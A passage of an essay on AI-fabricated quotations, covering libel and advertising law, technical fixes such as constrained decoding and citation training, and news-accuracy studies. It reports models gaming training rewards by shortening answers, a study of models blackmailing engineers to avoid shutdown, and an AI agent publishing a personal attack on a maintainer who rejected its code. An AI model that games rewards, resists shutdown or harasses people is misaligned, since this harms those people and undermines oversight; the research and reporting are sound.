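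Later claimants have got further. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a suit against Google after its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of serious crimes (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. The judge called it "sensational" but declined to rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. It looks weak, because the chatbot could have invented the account of its own design as it did the crimes.

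In September a federal judge in Illinois let most of a suit by the author James Keene go forward. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but the judge distinguished asking a model to "generate work product", with plenty of signs that it was unreliable, from "a basic Google search", according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). That distinction helps the makers of drafting tools, because an op-ed is work product.

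Keene had also complained to Google three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges in his amended complaint of 14 October that the errors continued into late September. Complaints made directly to a company may matter a great deal in future cases, because a company that has been told about a particular falsehood can less easily claim it didn't know.

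In June 2026, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh counted the eighth and ninth American libel suits over AI output in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). The same businessman sued both Google and X.AI. He says their chatbots reported a court finding of fraud, when the court had ruled against him only for failing to register a securities offering. This resembles a misstated view more than an outright invention, because the chatbots allegedly overstated what real documents said.

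The Regional Court of Munich went further than any of these when it treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

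The American rulings for Starbuck and Keene mean only that their allegations, if true, could support a claim. None of these cases involves a quotation that a user requested and then published, so they do little to strengthen or weaken the drafting-tool argument.

### Advertisements

Existing law supports the drafting-tool view most strongly in marketing. Under an FTC rule in force since October 2024, a business may not write, create or sell a customer or celebrity testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. A business also breaks the rule if it spreads a testimonial about its own product that it knew or should have known was false. "Should have known" is a far lower standard than actual malice. A marketing manager who uses a customer quotation written by an AI model without checking that the customer exists could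 well be liable, and civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

However, the rule depends on the FTC to enforce it, and a shopkeeper who finds her name under an invented testimonial can't sue under it. She may have other claims. Federal trademark law prohibits advertising that is likely to confuse people about whether someone endorses a product, although courts mostly apply this "false endorsement" claim to people whose names have commercial value. Many states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their names in advertising.

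The Supreme Court noted in the Falwell decision that the actual-malice standard, the hardest part of a libel claim, does not apply to publicity claims. If a bicycle company ran an advertisement with an invented quotation from Ruiz praising its bicycles, she wouldn't have to prove that the company knew it was false. But publicity laws concern commerce and would help her little against an op-ed or a campaign leaflet. California's statute expressly exempts the use of a name in connection with a political campaign.

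### Elections

More than half the American states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated content in elections, but nearly all of them target images, audio and video. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI supports S. 1213, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video about federal candidates. If Ruiz were running for federal office, the bill would cover a cloned recording of her endorsing the mileage charge but not the same words typed in an op-ed.

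New York is a partial exception. Its law lists text among the kinds of deceptive media but also requires the result to be visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality, a test poorly suited to typed sentences. A fake screenshot of a post by Ruiz might meet it. These laws also face constitutional challenges, and a federal judge struck down one of California's in 2025 on First Amendment grounds.

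Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations and professionals to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. An op-ed on road charging would presumably count. The duty doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, or to text that a human has reviewed and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

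That exemption nearly writes the drafting-tool view into law, since a publisher who accepts responsibility need not mention the tool. But even where the duty to disclose applies, it covers how the text was made, not whether its quotations are real. A properly labelled op-ed could still contain the false endorsement, and a newspaper that missed the error when reviewing the op-ed would not have to label it.

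### Where the law runs out

Libel suits are slow, and Ruiz faces voters in a week. Malcolm's profile of Masson appeared in December 1983, and the second of two trials ended in 1994. The jury found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but Masson lost because the jurors did not find the recklessness that the law requires, as MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* explains. American courts also very rarely block political speech in advance, so the most Ruiz can realistically hope for before the election is a correction.

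She may not even know whom to sue. If the quotation first appears in an anonymous post, she has to ask a court to make the platform identify the user, and many American courts require evidence for her claim first. Federal law generally shields the platform from liability for what its users post. A publisher in another country may be out of reach.

Professional norms work faster, but only on people who could lose their standing in a profession. Newspapers can dismiss reporters who print false quotations. The Public Relations Society of America expects its members to be honest and accurate, but it stopped emphasising enforcement of its code in 2000. American political consultants also have a code, in which they promise to avoid false or misleading attacks on an opponent. That promise doesn't cover a made-up endorsement from a popular senator, and volunteers who use chatbots haven't signed any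 code.

The most serious gap concerns writers who don't know that a quotation is false. Rosenbaum writes that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and he later found 26 quotations in it that did not hold up. Such a writer is careless at worst. A private person might win a libel case over that carelessness, since most states require only negligence, but Ruiz is a senator and has to prove actual malice.

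Ruiz would have the same trouble suing the company behind the model. In the Walters case, OpenAI's lawyers stressed that no employee knew of the output before the journalist saw it, and the same will be true of almost any quotation a model invents. So a false endorsement could lose Ruiz votes, and under *Sullivan* she would probably fail against both the writer and the company, since each could truthfully say they didn't know it was false. Making the writer responsible does little to prevent this, because the writer had no reason to think the quotation needed checking.

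## The case for using only words traced to a source

A third view is that the remedy is technical and shouldn't depend on the writer checking anything. A model may quote anyone in a persuasive draft, even a senator who would object, but only in words from a text it can cite.

For the mileage-charge op-ed, the model would have to find the transcript of Ruiz's speech before quoting her. It could then use her sentence about people who drive more, with a link. It couldn't use "Every free mile is a mile our children will pay for," because no transcript contains it. The check would be the same whoever was asking. It would also stop inventions that nobody asked for, even if the model didn't detect them, because they would have no source.

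### Getting exact words into a draft

In the simplest method, software finds the relevant passages and instructs the model to quote them word for word. The model can still get words wrong, but extra training on the task can help a lot. In a small test with interview transcripts, Chen and Ou used such training to raise one model's share of exact quotations from 25% to 81%.

Software can also block wrong words as the model writes, a technique called constrained decoding. Let c be the text before the quotation, s the part of the quotation written so far, and D the source documents. For each possible next token w, the software replaces the model's probability P with

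P′(w | c, s) = P(w | c, s) / Z if s followed by w appears in D, and 0 otherwise,

where Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The model may also close the quotation. Once it has written "People who drive more", it can only stop or continue with "should", so it can't change Ruiz's word to "must".

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind. The model could write anything in its answer. Special symbols then marked the start of the source, where the model could write only the title of a real document and a passage from one. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a document identifier and an exact snippet follow every claim.

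Constrained decoding guarantees that quoted words appear in the source, but not that they are well chosen. When Menick and colleagues applied it to a model that had seen only a few examples of the task, raters found 21% of the answers both plausible and supported by their quotations. The figure was 42% when the model wrote only the answer and software then picked the passage closest to it in wording.

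In copying by reference, software inserts the quotations instead of the model typing them. The software first numbers the sentences of Ruiz's speech. Where the op-ed needs a quotation, the model writes a reference such as "speech, sentence 1", and the software replaces it with that sentence in quotation marks. Willison describes a version by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting. If the model names the wrong sentence, the draft contains a real remark that doesn't fit, which an editor is more likely to notice than an invented one that does.

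Some companies sell tools that return the source text along with an answer. Anthropic's tool for developers splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to Claude, which cites the sentences it relies on. *Citations*, the tool's documentation, guarantees that these citations point to real places in the documents, because software extracts the cited text. But Claude still writes the prose that the extracted text is attached to, so an op-ed could misquote Ruiz even when the attached source has her correct words. A developer who wants accurate quotations should paste the extracted text into the draft and have the software reject any quotation without a citation, since Anthropic warns, in an example about extracting fields from a document, that the tool doesn't guarantee a citation for each field.

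*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) takes the strictest approach, answering research questions only with exact passages and returning an empty list when a document has nothing relevant. This method couldn't produce a decent op-ed, but a campaign could use it to collect quotations and then have another model write the text around them.

The last method lets the model write freely and checks the draft afterwards. A program searches the source for each quotation and deletes any it can't find or replaces them with a placeholder. The program needs a sensible definition of a match, because a quotation may differ from the source only in minor punctuation. In the test by Chen and Ou, 47% of GPT-5.4's quotations were exact, or 59% if differences in punctuation are ignored. Li and colleagues describe a more ambitious method, RARR, which searches for evidence after a model has finished writing and edits the unsupported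 parts while keeping as much of the text as possible. For quotations, deleting is safer than editing, because changing an invented sentence to resemble the nearest real one may just produce an altered quotation.

A text search can't judge whether a genuine quotation supports the sentence around it, so a person or another model has to check that. Clear instructions help the model. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, models caught more of the difficult bad citations when told to look for the quoted words on the cited page and to reject pages that merely share a topic. The share they caught rose by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on one set of legal passages and by 6.5 to 35.5 on another. GPT-5 improved by 10.5 points even on passages with no word-for-word quotation, so the instructions did more than prompt it to match strings.

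### Training models to quote

These methods need source documents and extra software, and someone asking a chatbot for an op-ed may have neither. Researchers have therefore also tried to train models to quote and cite accurately.

An early example is GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and used the results to write an answer with one supporting quotation. Paid raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The researchers first trained Gopher on about 5,000 answers that passed both tests. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They used its scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely,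 and subtracted 2 if an answer broke the required format, for example because its quotation didn't match the source.

After the first stage, the model already quoted exactly about 75% of the time without constrained decoding. The best versions wrote 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. The best version on the factual questions was trained without reinforcement learning, so much of the benefit came from choosing among many attempts.

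GopherCite was always given web pages to quote from. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) instead describes Quote-Tuning, a method for training models to quote from memory. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions, and a program measures how much of each answer appears word for word in Wikipedia. The program then pairs answers of similar length where one quotes clearly more than the other, and the model is trained to favour the one that quotes more. For a small Llama 2 model, the share of text matching Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On a test about common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%.

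However, "quoting" in this experiment means reusing Wikipedia's wording, with or without quotation marks, and the score doesn't depend on who said the words. An invented statement by Ruiz could score well if it used enough stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is no higher for one long quotation than for many short ones, and a writer can combine genuine fragments of a speech into something the speaker never meant. Quote-Tuning is good evidence that models can learn to reproduce more of what they have memorized, but weak evidence that such training would prevent misattribution.

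Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to identify the sentences in a long document that its statements came from. Their reward needs no human raters. It compares how probable the model finds its own statement r when it sees only the cited sentences E with how probable it finds r when it sees the document C without them:

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

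A citation scores highly if the statement remains likely with the cited sentences and becomes unlikely without them. The researchers generated ten possible citations for each statement and used 2,000 documents to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the best one. A combined score for how relevant the citations were and how well they supported the statements rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose the best of ten citations as it answered.

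This reward shows which sentences the model relied on, but not whether it understood them. If the model misread Ruiz's first sentence as support for the bill, removing that sentence would make "Senator Ruiz backs the charge" less probable. The model would therefore earn a high reward for citing that sentence, even though its statement about Ruiz is false.

Models also find shortcuts to high rewards. The best of the ten citations tended to be slightly longer, and when Chuang and colleagues didn't correct for that, the model learned to cite more text, much of it irrelevant. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe a more drastic shortcut. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of sentences in its answers that the retrieved passages supported. The reward rose from 87 to 99 out of 100, but only because the answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of text copied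 from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. When the researchers penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

They judge each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. During training, they compare each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote in several answers to the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from appearing in a good answer. In tests on four models and five sets of questions, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38% at the median, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

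Readers want the quotations in an op-ed to be exact copies, but copying is a fault in the rest of its prose. A developer who adapted this method would therefore need one standard that rewards only exact copies inside quotation marks and another that rewards original, supported sentences outside them.

### Making invention unprofitable

These experiments trained models to answer questions. Persuasive writing is harder because an invented endorsement can make a draft more persuasive. Suppose a developer trains a model with the reward

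R = P − λU

where P is a score for persuasiveness, U is the number of unsupported quotations that a checker catches, and λ is the penalty for each one. If an invented quotation adds g to the persuasiveness score and the checker catches it with probability d, inventing it changes the reward by g − λd on average. Inventing is unprofitable only if λ > g/d.

For example, if invented quotations each add 0.08 to the reward and the checker catches 30% of them, the penalty must exceed 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, to discourage them. At a penalty of 0.20, each one would still gain 0.02 on average, so training would encourage the model to invent quotations.

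The developer can't set the penalty too high, because checkers also flag genuine quotations by mistake. If a genuine quotation adds 0.05 and the checker wrongly flags one in ten, any penalty above 0.50 will on average outweigh that gain. The penalty therefore has to fall between 0.27 and 0.50. If the checker caught only 5% of inventions, the penalty would have to exceed 1.60 to deter them, and the model would learn not to quote anyone.

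The average catch rate can also mislead, because training reinforces whichever inventions go uncaught. A model might learn to credit its best lines to county officials whose speeches aren't online. Requiring a source helps a great deal because the checker then only has to confirm that the draft points to a document containing the words, which should catch nearly every invention. Without that requirement, the checker has to establish that the official never said them, and it will often fail. At a catch rate of 95%, a penalty of 0.085 is enough.

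If nobody checks the sources, the reward may well favour invention. Naboulsi trained a simple model to score answers on the surface features of their citations, ignoring whether the cited works existed. It gave higher scores to the answers of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A partial check solves only part of this problem. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, 60% of the citation reward depends on whether the sources support the claims and are relevant to them. The other 40% depends on whether the citations point to documents that the model retrieved. A report with valid but useless citations could therefore earn 0.4 out of 1. For op-eds, it would be better to give credit for a source only if it contains the quotation.

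### Training a model to leave a gap

A model that can't find a quotation needs an acceptable alternative to inventing one. Naboulsi summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that standard training and tests reward confident guessing over admitting uncertainty. The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a correct quotation scores 1 point, a false one loses 3 and a gap scores 0. If a quotation has probability p of being correct, the expected score for including it is p − 3(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so below that the model should leave a gap.

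This works only if the developer has a usable measure of certainty, and models' own statements of confidence are a poor one. Menick and colleagues instead used their reward model and had GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on explanations.

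Permission to abstain may not be enough without training. Naboulsi added it to the prompt for models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and they almost never abstained. But training can also make a model abstain too often, as it did with the model that declined most of its questions. This is easier to avoid with op-eds, because the model can leave out one quotation and still write everything else. In place of the quotation, it can add a placeholder or summarise in its own words what Ruiz said, and the developer should reward finished op-eds that do either.

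### Whether the training carries over

After training on thousands of requests for op-eds about senators, a model might stop inventing quotations in them but still invent a customer's praise in an advertisement. Research on a different kind of misbehaviour suggests that this risk is real.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas, but its misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model discussing its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training on cases close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits of other situations. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about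 their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit.

Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Fabricated quotations are a fairly narrow problem, since a program can check for them, but misstated views are a much broader one. A model that had learned only to avoid false quotations could still falsely report, without quotation marks, that Ruiz now supports the charge. It therefore seems wise to penalise invented quotations directly while also teaching the model why readers rely on quotation marks and why people object to having views invented for them. The developer should then test the model on kinds of text not used in training, such as testimonials from private individuals.

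This is an argument by analogy, since blackmail and misquotation are different failures. Quote-Tuning provides some more direct support. After training on one set of questions, the Llama 2 model also quoted more on another, where the share of matching text rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. But both sets asked for explanations or facts, and neither gave the model an incentive to produce a particular quotation.

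### What a source can't guarantee

A traced quotation can still mislead, as Ruiz's first sentence does without her second. Tools that split documents into sentences may make this mistake more likely because they separate the two. Software should give the model the surrounding paragraph, or the whole speech if it is short. Menick and colleagues suggest using a second model to look for quotations that count against the claim, which in this case would be Ruiz's second sentence.

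A source can also be out of date. If Ruiz voted for an amended bill next year, her old speech would still be a genuine source for her opposition, but an op-ed that quoted it without a date would misstate her view. A model should search for her latest statement on the bill, even after it has found a quotation that suits the argument, and date whatever it quotes. The search may still miss the change, particularly if she announced it at a town meeting.

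Exact copying doesn't help when the source is wrong. GopherCite had no defence against unreliable pages, and on the test about common misconceptions its answers were plausible and supported 59% of the time but truthful and informative only 22% of the time. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues doubt that a list of approved sources would solve the problem, since even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every claim. Reliable sources are a little easier to find for politicians' words than for facts in general, because there is often an official transcript or a recording. A model should prefer those to a newspaper's report, and a newspaper's report to a quotation website.

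Often there is nothing to quote. Ruiz has never spoken about the fuel tax, and probably no document records that she hasn't. Town councillors may leave hardly any written record, so a strict source requirement makes prominent people easier to quote than obscure ones. In most such cases, the writer can leave out the quotation or ask the person for one. Ruiz's press officer can't do either, so a source requirement needs the same exception that a fixed rule does, for draft quotations clearly labelled as awaiting the speaker's approval.

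## How often models fabricate or alter quotations

All three policies have drawbacks, and whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on how often models get quotations wrong. The best figures come from journalists who asked chatbots about the news and checked the quotations in the answers. In the largest such test, about one in eight answers that quoted somebody had a serious error in a quotation. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for op-eds, campaign texts or advertisements, where the evidence is mostly a handful of embarrassing cases.

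### Tests on news questions

*AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Price, 2025) describes a test in which the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. The BBC collected the answers in December 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and its journalists judged 362 of them. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations that the assistants credited to BBC articles were reworded or did not appear in the article.

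The BBC then ran a much larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers tests by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of the same four assistants. In total, 271 of their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker.

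The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) led with the finding that 45% of answers had a significant problem. That often-repeated figure covers problems of every kind, most commonly poor sourcing. Only 1,053 of the answers contained a direct quotation, and the journalists found a significant quotation error, one that could materially mislead a reader, in 12% of those. They also recorded smaller errors, which the EBU and BBC list in an appendix.

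| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant quotation errors | Minor quotation errors | No quotation errors | Judge unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 65 (25%) | 158 (60%) | 11 (4%) |
| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 43 (23%) | 134 (71%) | 5 (3%) |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 103 (36%) | 99 (34%) | 29 (10%) |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 80 (26%) | 192 (62%) | 6 (2%) |
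| All four | 1,053 | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 583 (55%) | 51 (5%) |

If minor errors count, 40% of the answers with quotations included at least one wrong quotation. Most answers had no quotations, so only about 5% of all answers contained a seriously wrong one. Copilot had the lowest error rate and quoted least often, in 28% of its answers compared with 46% for Perplexity.

The errors varied. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity listed several lines under the heading "Key Quotes". One, credited to a city council spokesperson, was not in the cited article, and the BBC could not find it elsewhere. Another was from a union leader who had complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept her figure and roughly her meaning but replaced most of her words with blander ones.

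In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity changed the meaning of a European Parliament statement. The Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity reported it as saying that Türkiye had not met them. ChatGPT attributed a remark by a Ukrainian minister to the country's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited source named the minister correctly.

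Another of ChatGPT's errors probably came from news reports. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, had said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT presented a version of their wording as a direct quotation from him. A human writer working from the same reports could easily have made the same mistake.

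### What the percentages mean

A quotation that doesn't appear in the cited source may be a real remark with the wrong link attached. This matters most for Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Some of its 59 serious quotation errors may be real quotations that the journalists couldn't find in the sources Gemini cited. The 12% therefore measures quotations that a reader couldn't rely on, and the share that nobody said must be somewhat smaller.

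The BBC's 13% and the later 12% look like the same result, but the BBC counted quotations and the larger study counted answers, which could contain several quotations each. If each quotation has probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with k quotations contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the BBC's rate of 13% per quotation, an answer with three quotations would contain at least one error 34% of the time.

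The same formula can also convert a rate per answer into a rate per quotation. If every answer with quotations in the larger study had two of them, serious errors in 12% of answers would imply serious errors in about 6% of quotations, well below the BBC's 13%. But the BBC's figure seems to include any alteration, however small. Including minor errors in the larger study would raise its rate to about 22% of quotations, well above 13%. The two studies therefore don't show whether assistants got better or worse at quoting.

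Errors probably aren't independent either. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a small test in which three AI tools answered 40 questions about documents they had been given. Only 12 answers contained anything invented, but those usually contained several inventions. The average per faulty answer was 1.5 for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM (a Google tool for asking questions about one's own documents) and 4 for Gemini. If quotation errors cluster in the same way, the rate per quotation is higher than the formula suggests, and an editor who finds one bad quotation in a draft has reason to distrust the others.

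The broadcasters have a stake in these results, since they want stricter rules for AI companies. But they hid the assistants' names from the journalists who judged the answers, rechecked every significant error and published the counts, which makes the results hard to dismiss. The 12% could be a little low, because rechecking reported errors removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the journalists missed. A more serious gap is the lack of the same check on answers written by people. Reporters misquote too, so without a human figure it is hard to know how much of the 12% is due to the technology.

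Some of the test conditions favored the assistants. The questions were ones that audiences really ask, and nobody tried to trick the models. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so an ordinary user asking about the same articles might get an answer from an assistant that can't open them. However, the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material may have made errors more likely, by leading an assistant to credit that broadcaster with things it hadn't published.

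The figures are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, are several generations behind current models, and OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by the time the study came out. The BBC's two rounds suggest that overall accuracy has improved somewhat. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, though ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve.

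Nobody seems to have repeated the study in 2026. The EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called in July for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The time required may be part of the reason, since the journalists said that checking one answer thoroughly could take hours.

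### Naming the speaker of a real quotation

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models can identify who wrote a real quotation, rather than how often they fabricate or alter one. The best of the eleven models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were right only 25% to 27% of the time on one set of nearly 8,000 quotations and 21% to 23% on another. At least six of the others scored below 10% on both.

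It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the quotations these models write are false. Naming a speaker and writing a quotation are different tasks. To name the speaker, a model needs to estimate

P(speaker | words)

while an op-ed that has just introduced Senator Ruiz requires it to continue from

P(words | speaker, subject, argument so far).

The naming test doesn't measure how accurately a model quotes people. A model could identify Ruiz as the speaker of everything she has ever said and still invent a quotation for her, because the likeliest continuation of an op-ed needn't be something she said. Another model might fail the test because its training data didn't include her, yet copy her sentence perfectly from a transcript. The test also uses only real quotations with real authors, so every question has a right answer. It therefore can't show whether a model asked for a quotation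 from Ruiz in favour of the mileage charge would respond that none exists.

The quotations were also deliberately hard. Berman and colleagues tested whether models credit some groups more reliably than others, so they matched authors of different races and genders by fame, using the number of Google results for each name. This brought in many little-known writers, and models do better with famous ones. The models worked from memory, without a search tool, and all but one had reasoning switched off.

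All eleven models were most accurate for white men and usually least accurate for black women. Even among equally famous people, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named white men correctly about 10 percentage points more often than any other group. The experiment didn't test how models write about politicians, but if they are similarly uneven there, some people will lose credit for their own words more often than others.

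The result most relevant to persuasive drafts comes from a different prompt, where the researchers asked the models to summarise the original context of each quotation without asking for a name. On the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right author in 13% of its answers and nobody in about 58%, which leaves about 29% in which it named somebody else. For Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, the same subtraction gives about 49%. Software picked out the names automatically, so some may belong to people the answer mentioned for another reason. Still, a campaigner who half remembers a line about roads and asks a model to work it into a speech could easily credit it to the wrong person.

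Providing sources nearly solved this problem. When the prompt included the quotation and its author's name among four similar entries, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name about 4% of the time on the first set, compared with 87% without the sources. This is encouraging for requiring sources, although the model did not have to find the right source itself.

### Why there is no figure for op-eds

The nearest thing to a count of fabricated quotations in published writing is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The researchers checked 100 news articles that detection software had labelled as AI-generated and 100 it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Typical errors included fabricated quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events, so the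 share of the AI-generated articles with a fabricated quotation is at most 41% and could be much lower.

This audit improves on the tests of chatbots by including a human comparison and by covering articles that newspapers published, where the errors had survived any editing. But a newspaper that prints whole articles written by AI may also have few editors, so some of the difference between 41% and 5% may come from the newsroom rather than the model.

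The same paper shows that op-eds should be counted separately. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, AI use in opinion articles rose about 25-fold in three years, and by the summer of 2025 it was more common there than in the newspapers' other articles. The software found a mixture of human and AI writing in about 86% of the opinion articles with signs of AI use. A false quotation in a mixed article could come from either the human or the AI, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the published text alone.

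Invented academic references are easier to count than invented quotations because databases list the real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sent the same requests to ten models and classed between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Haiku 4.5) of their references as invented. The relative gap in counts was wider because GPT-5-mini produced at most 3,555 references, of which no more than about 400 were invented, while Haiku 4.5 produced at least 5,393, of which more than 3,000 were invented. For op-eds, too, it would be worth counting the false quotations in each draft as well as the share of quotations that are false, since a model that quotes more often can mislead more readers at the same error rate.

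These rates don't apply directly to an op-ed about the mileage charge. The broadcasters chose questions on which they had already published articles, so the assistants had plenty of relevant material to quote. Ruiz has made only one speech on the subject, and it counts against the op-ed's conclusion. An assistant can also answer a question about tariffs without quoting anyone, as 61% of the answers in the EBU and BBC study did, but a testimonial has to quote somebody. The assistants were also searching the web, while many people who ask for a draft don't use web search or don't realise it is switched off.

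Other differences favour op-eds. The writer may paste in Ruiz's speech and tell the model to use nothing else, though this doesn't prevent all invention. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found something invented in 6 of ChatGPT's 15 answers about supplied documents, but in only 2 of NotebookLM's 15, so the choice of tool may help. The writer will also usually revise the draft and may know the senator's record well. The error rate is probably higher than in the news tests when a model drafts from memory and lower when it works from a transcript, but this is a guess. It is a separate question whether asking a model to persuade people makes it less accurate.

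### Summaries that became quotations

Published cases can't fill this gap, but they show how false quotations get into print. In the most common type of 2026 case, a writer asks an AI tool about a real text, gets back a summary or paraphrase, and prints it as the speaker's own words.

One of these cases began in February 2026, when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, submitted a change to the code of Matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it because the project wanted a person involved in such contributions. The agent then published a blog post that accused him by name of gatekeeping and prejudice, and attributed his decision to insecurity and a fear that AI would replace him.

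The agent's post was a persuasive text about a living person, and it attributed motives to Shambaugh that he says he didn't have, without inventing a quotation. Shambaugh wrote about the attack on his blog, and Ars Technica covered the story in an article that quoted him at some length, including several sentences he had never written.

Shambaugh noticed the false quotations because he knew what his own post said. He first guessed that an AI tool had been unable to open his blog, which blocked such tools, and had made up something plausible. The reporter, however, said he was ill at the time and had first tried a tool designed to extract exact quotations. When it wouldn't process the post, he pasted the text into ChatGPT and used the paraphrase it returned. Shambaugh's guess was sensible, but even the person misquoted can't tell from the false words how they were produced. Ars Technica retracted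 the article and later dismissed the reporter. The original post was public, and checking the quotations against it would have taken a few minutes.

Peter Vandermeersch's case, in March 2026, involved many more quotations. Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC, had turned AI summaries into quotations in a newsletter about the press and democracy. NRC reporters contacted people he had quoted, and several said they had never spoken the words. NRC counted dozens of false quotations, and the media company Mediahuis suspended him from his post there.

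Vandermeersch had warned colleagues about this danger. His case suggests that knowing models invent things isn't enough to make someone check, at least when the invented sentence is good. Such errors also accumulate, because a newsletter has no copy desk to catch them and each quotation that nobody challenged must have made the method look a little safer.

In May 2026, a New York Times article attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, a remark that was really an AI tool's summary of his views. The tool had presented the summary as a quotation. In an editors' note, the newspaper acknowledged the error and said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The editors replaced the remark with words from a speech Poilievre had given.

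This is the closest of the 2026 cases to the Ruiz example because it also involves a summary of a politician's views. A good summary of this kind sounds like something the politician would say, so neither the reporter nor an editor who knew Canadian politics had much reason to question it. Poilievre speaks often and most of his speeches are on record, so a text search would have caught what people familiar with his views missed.

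### Quotations changed in editing
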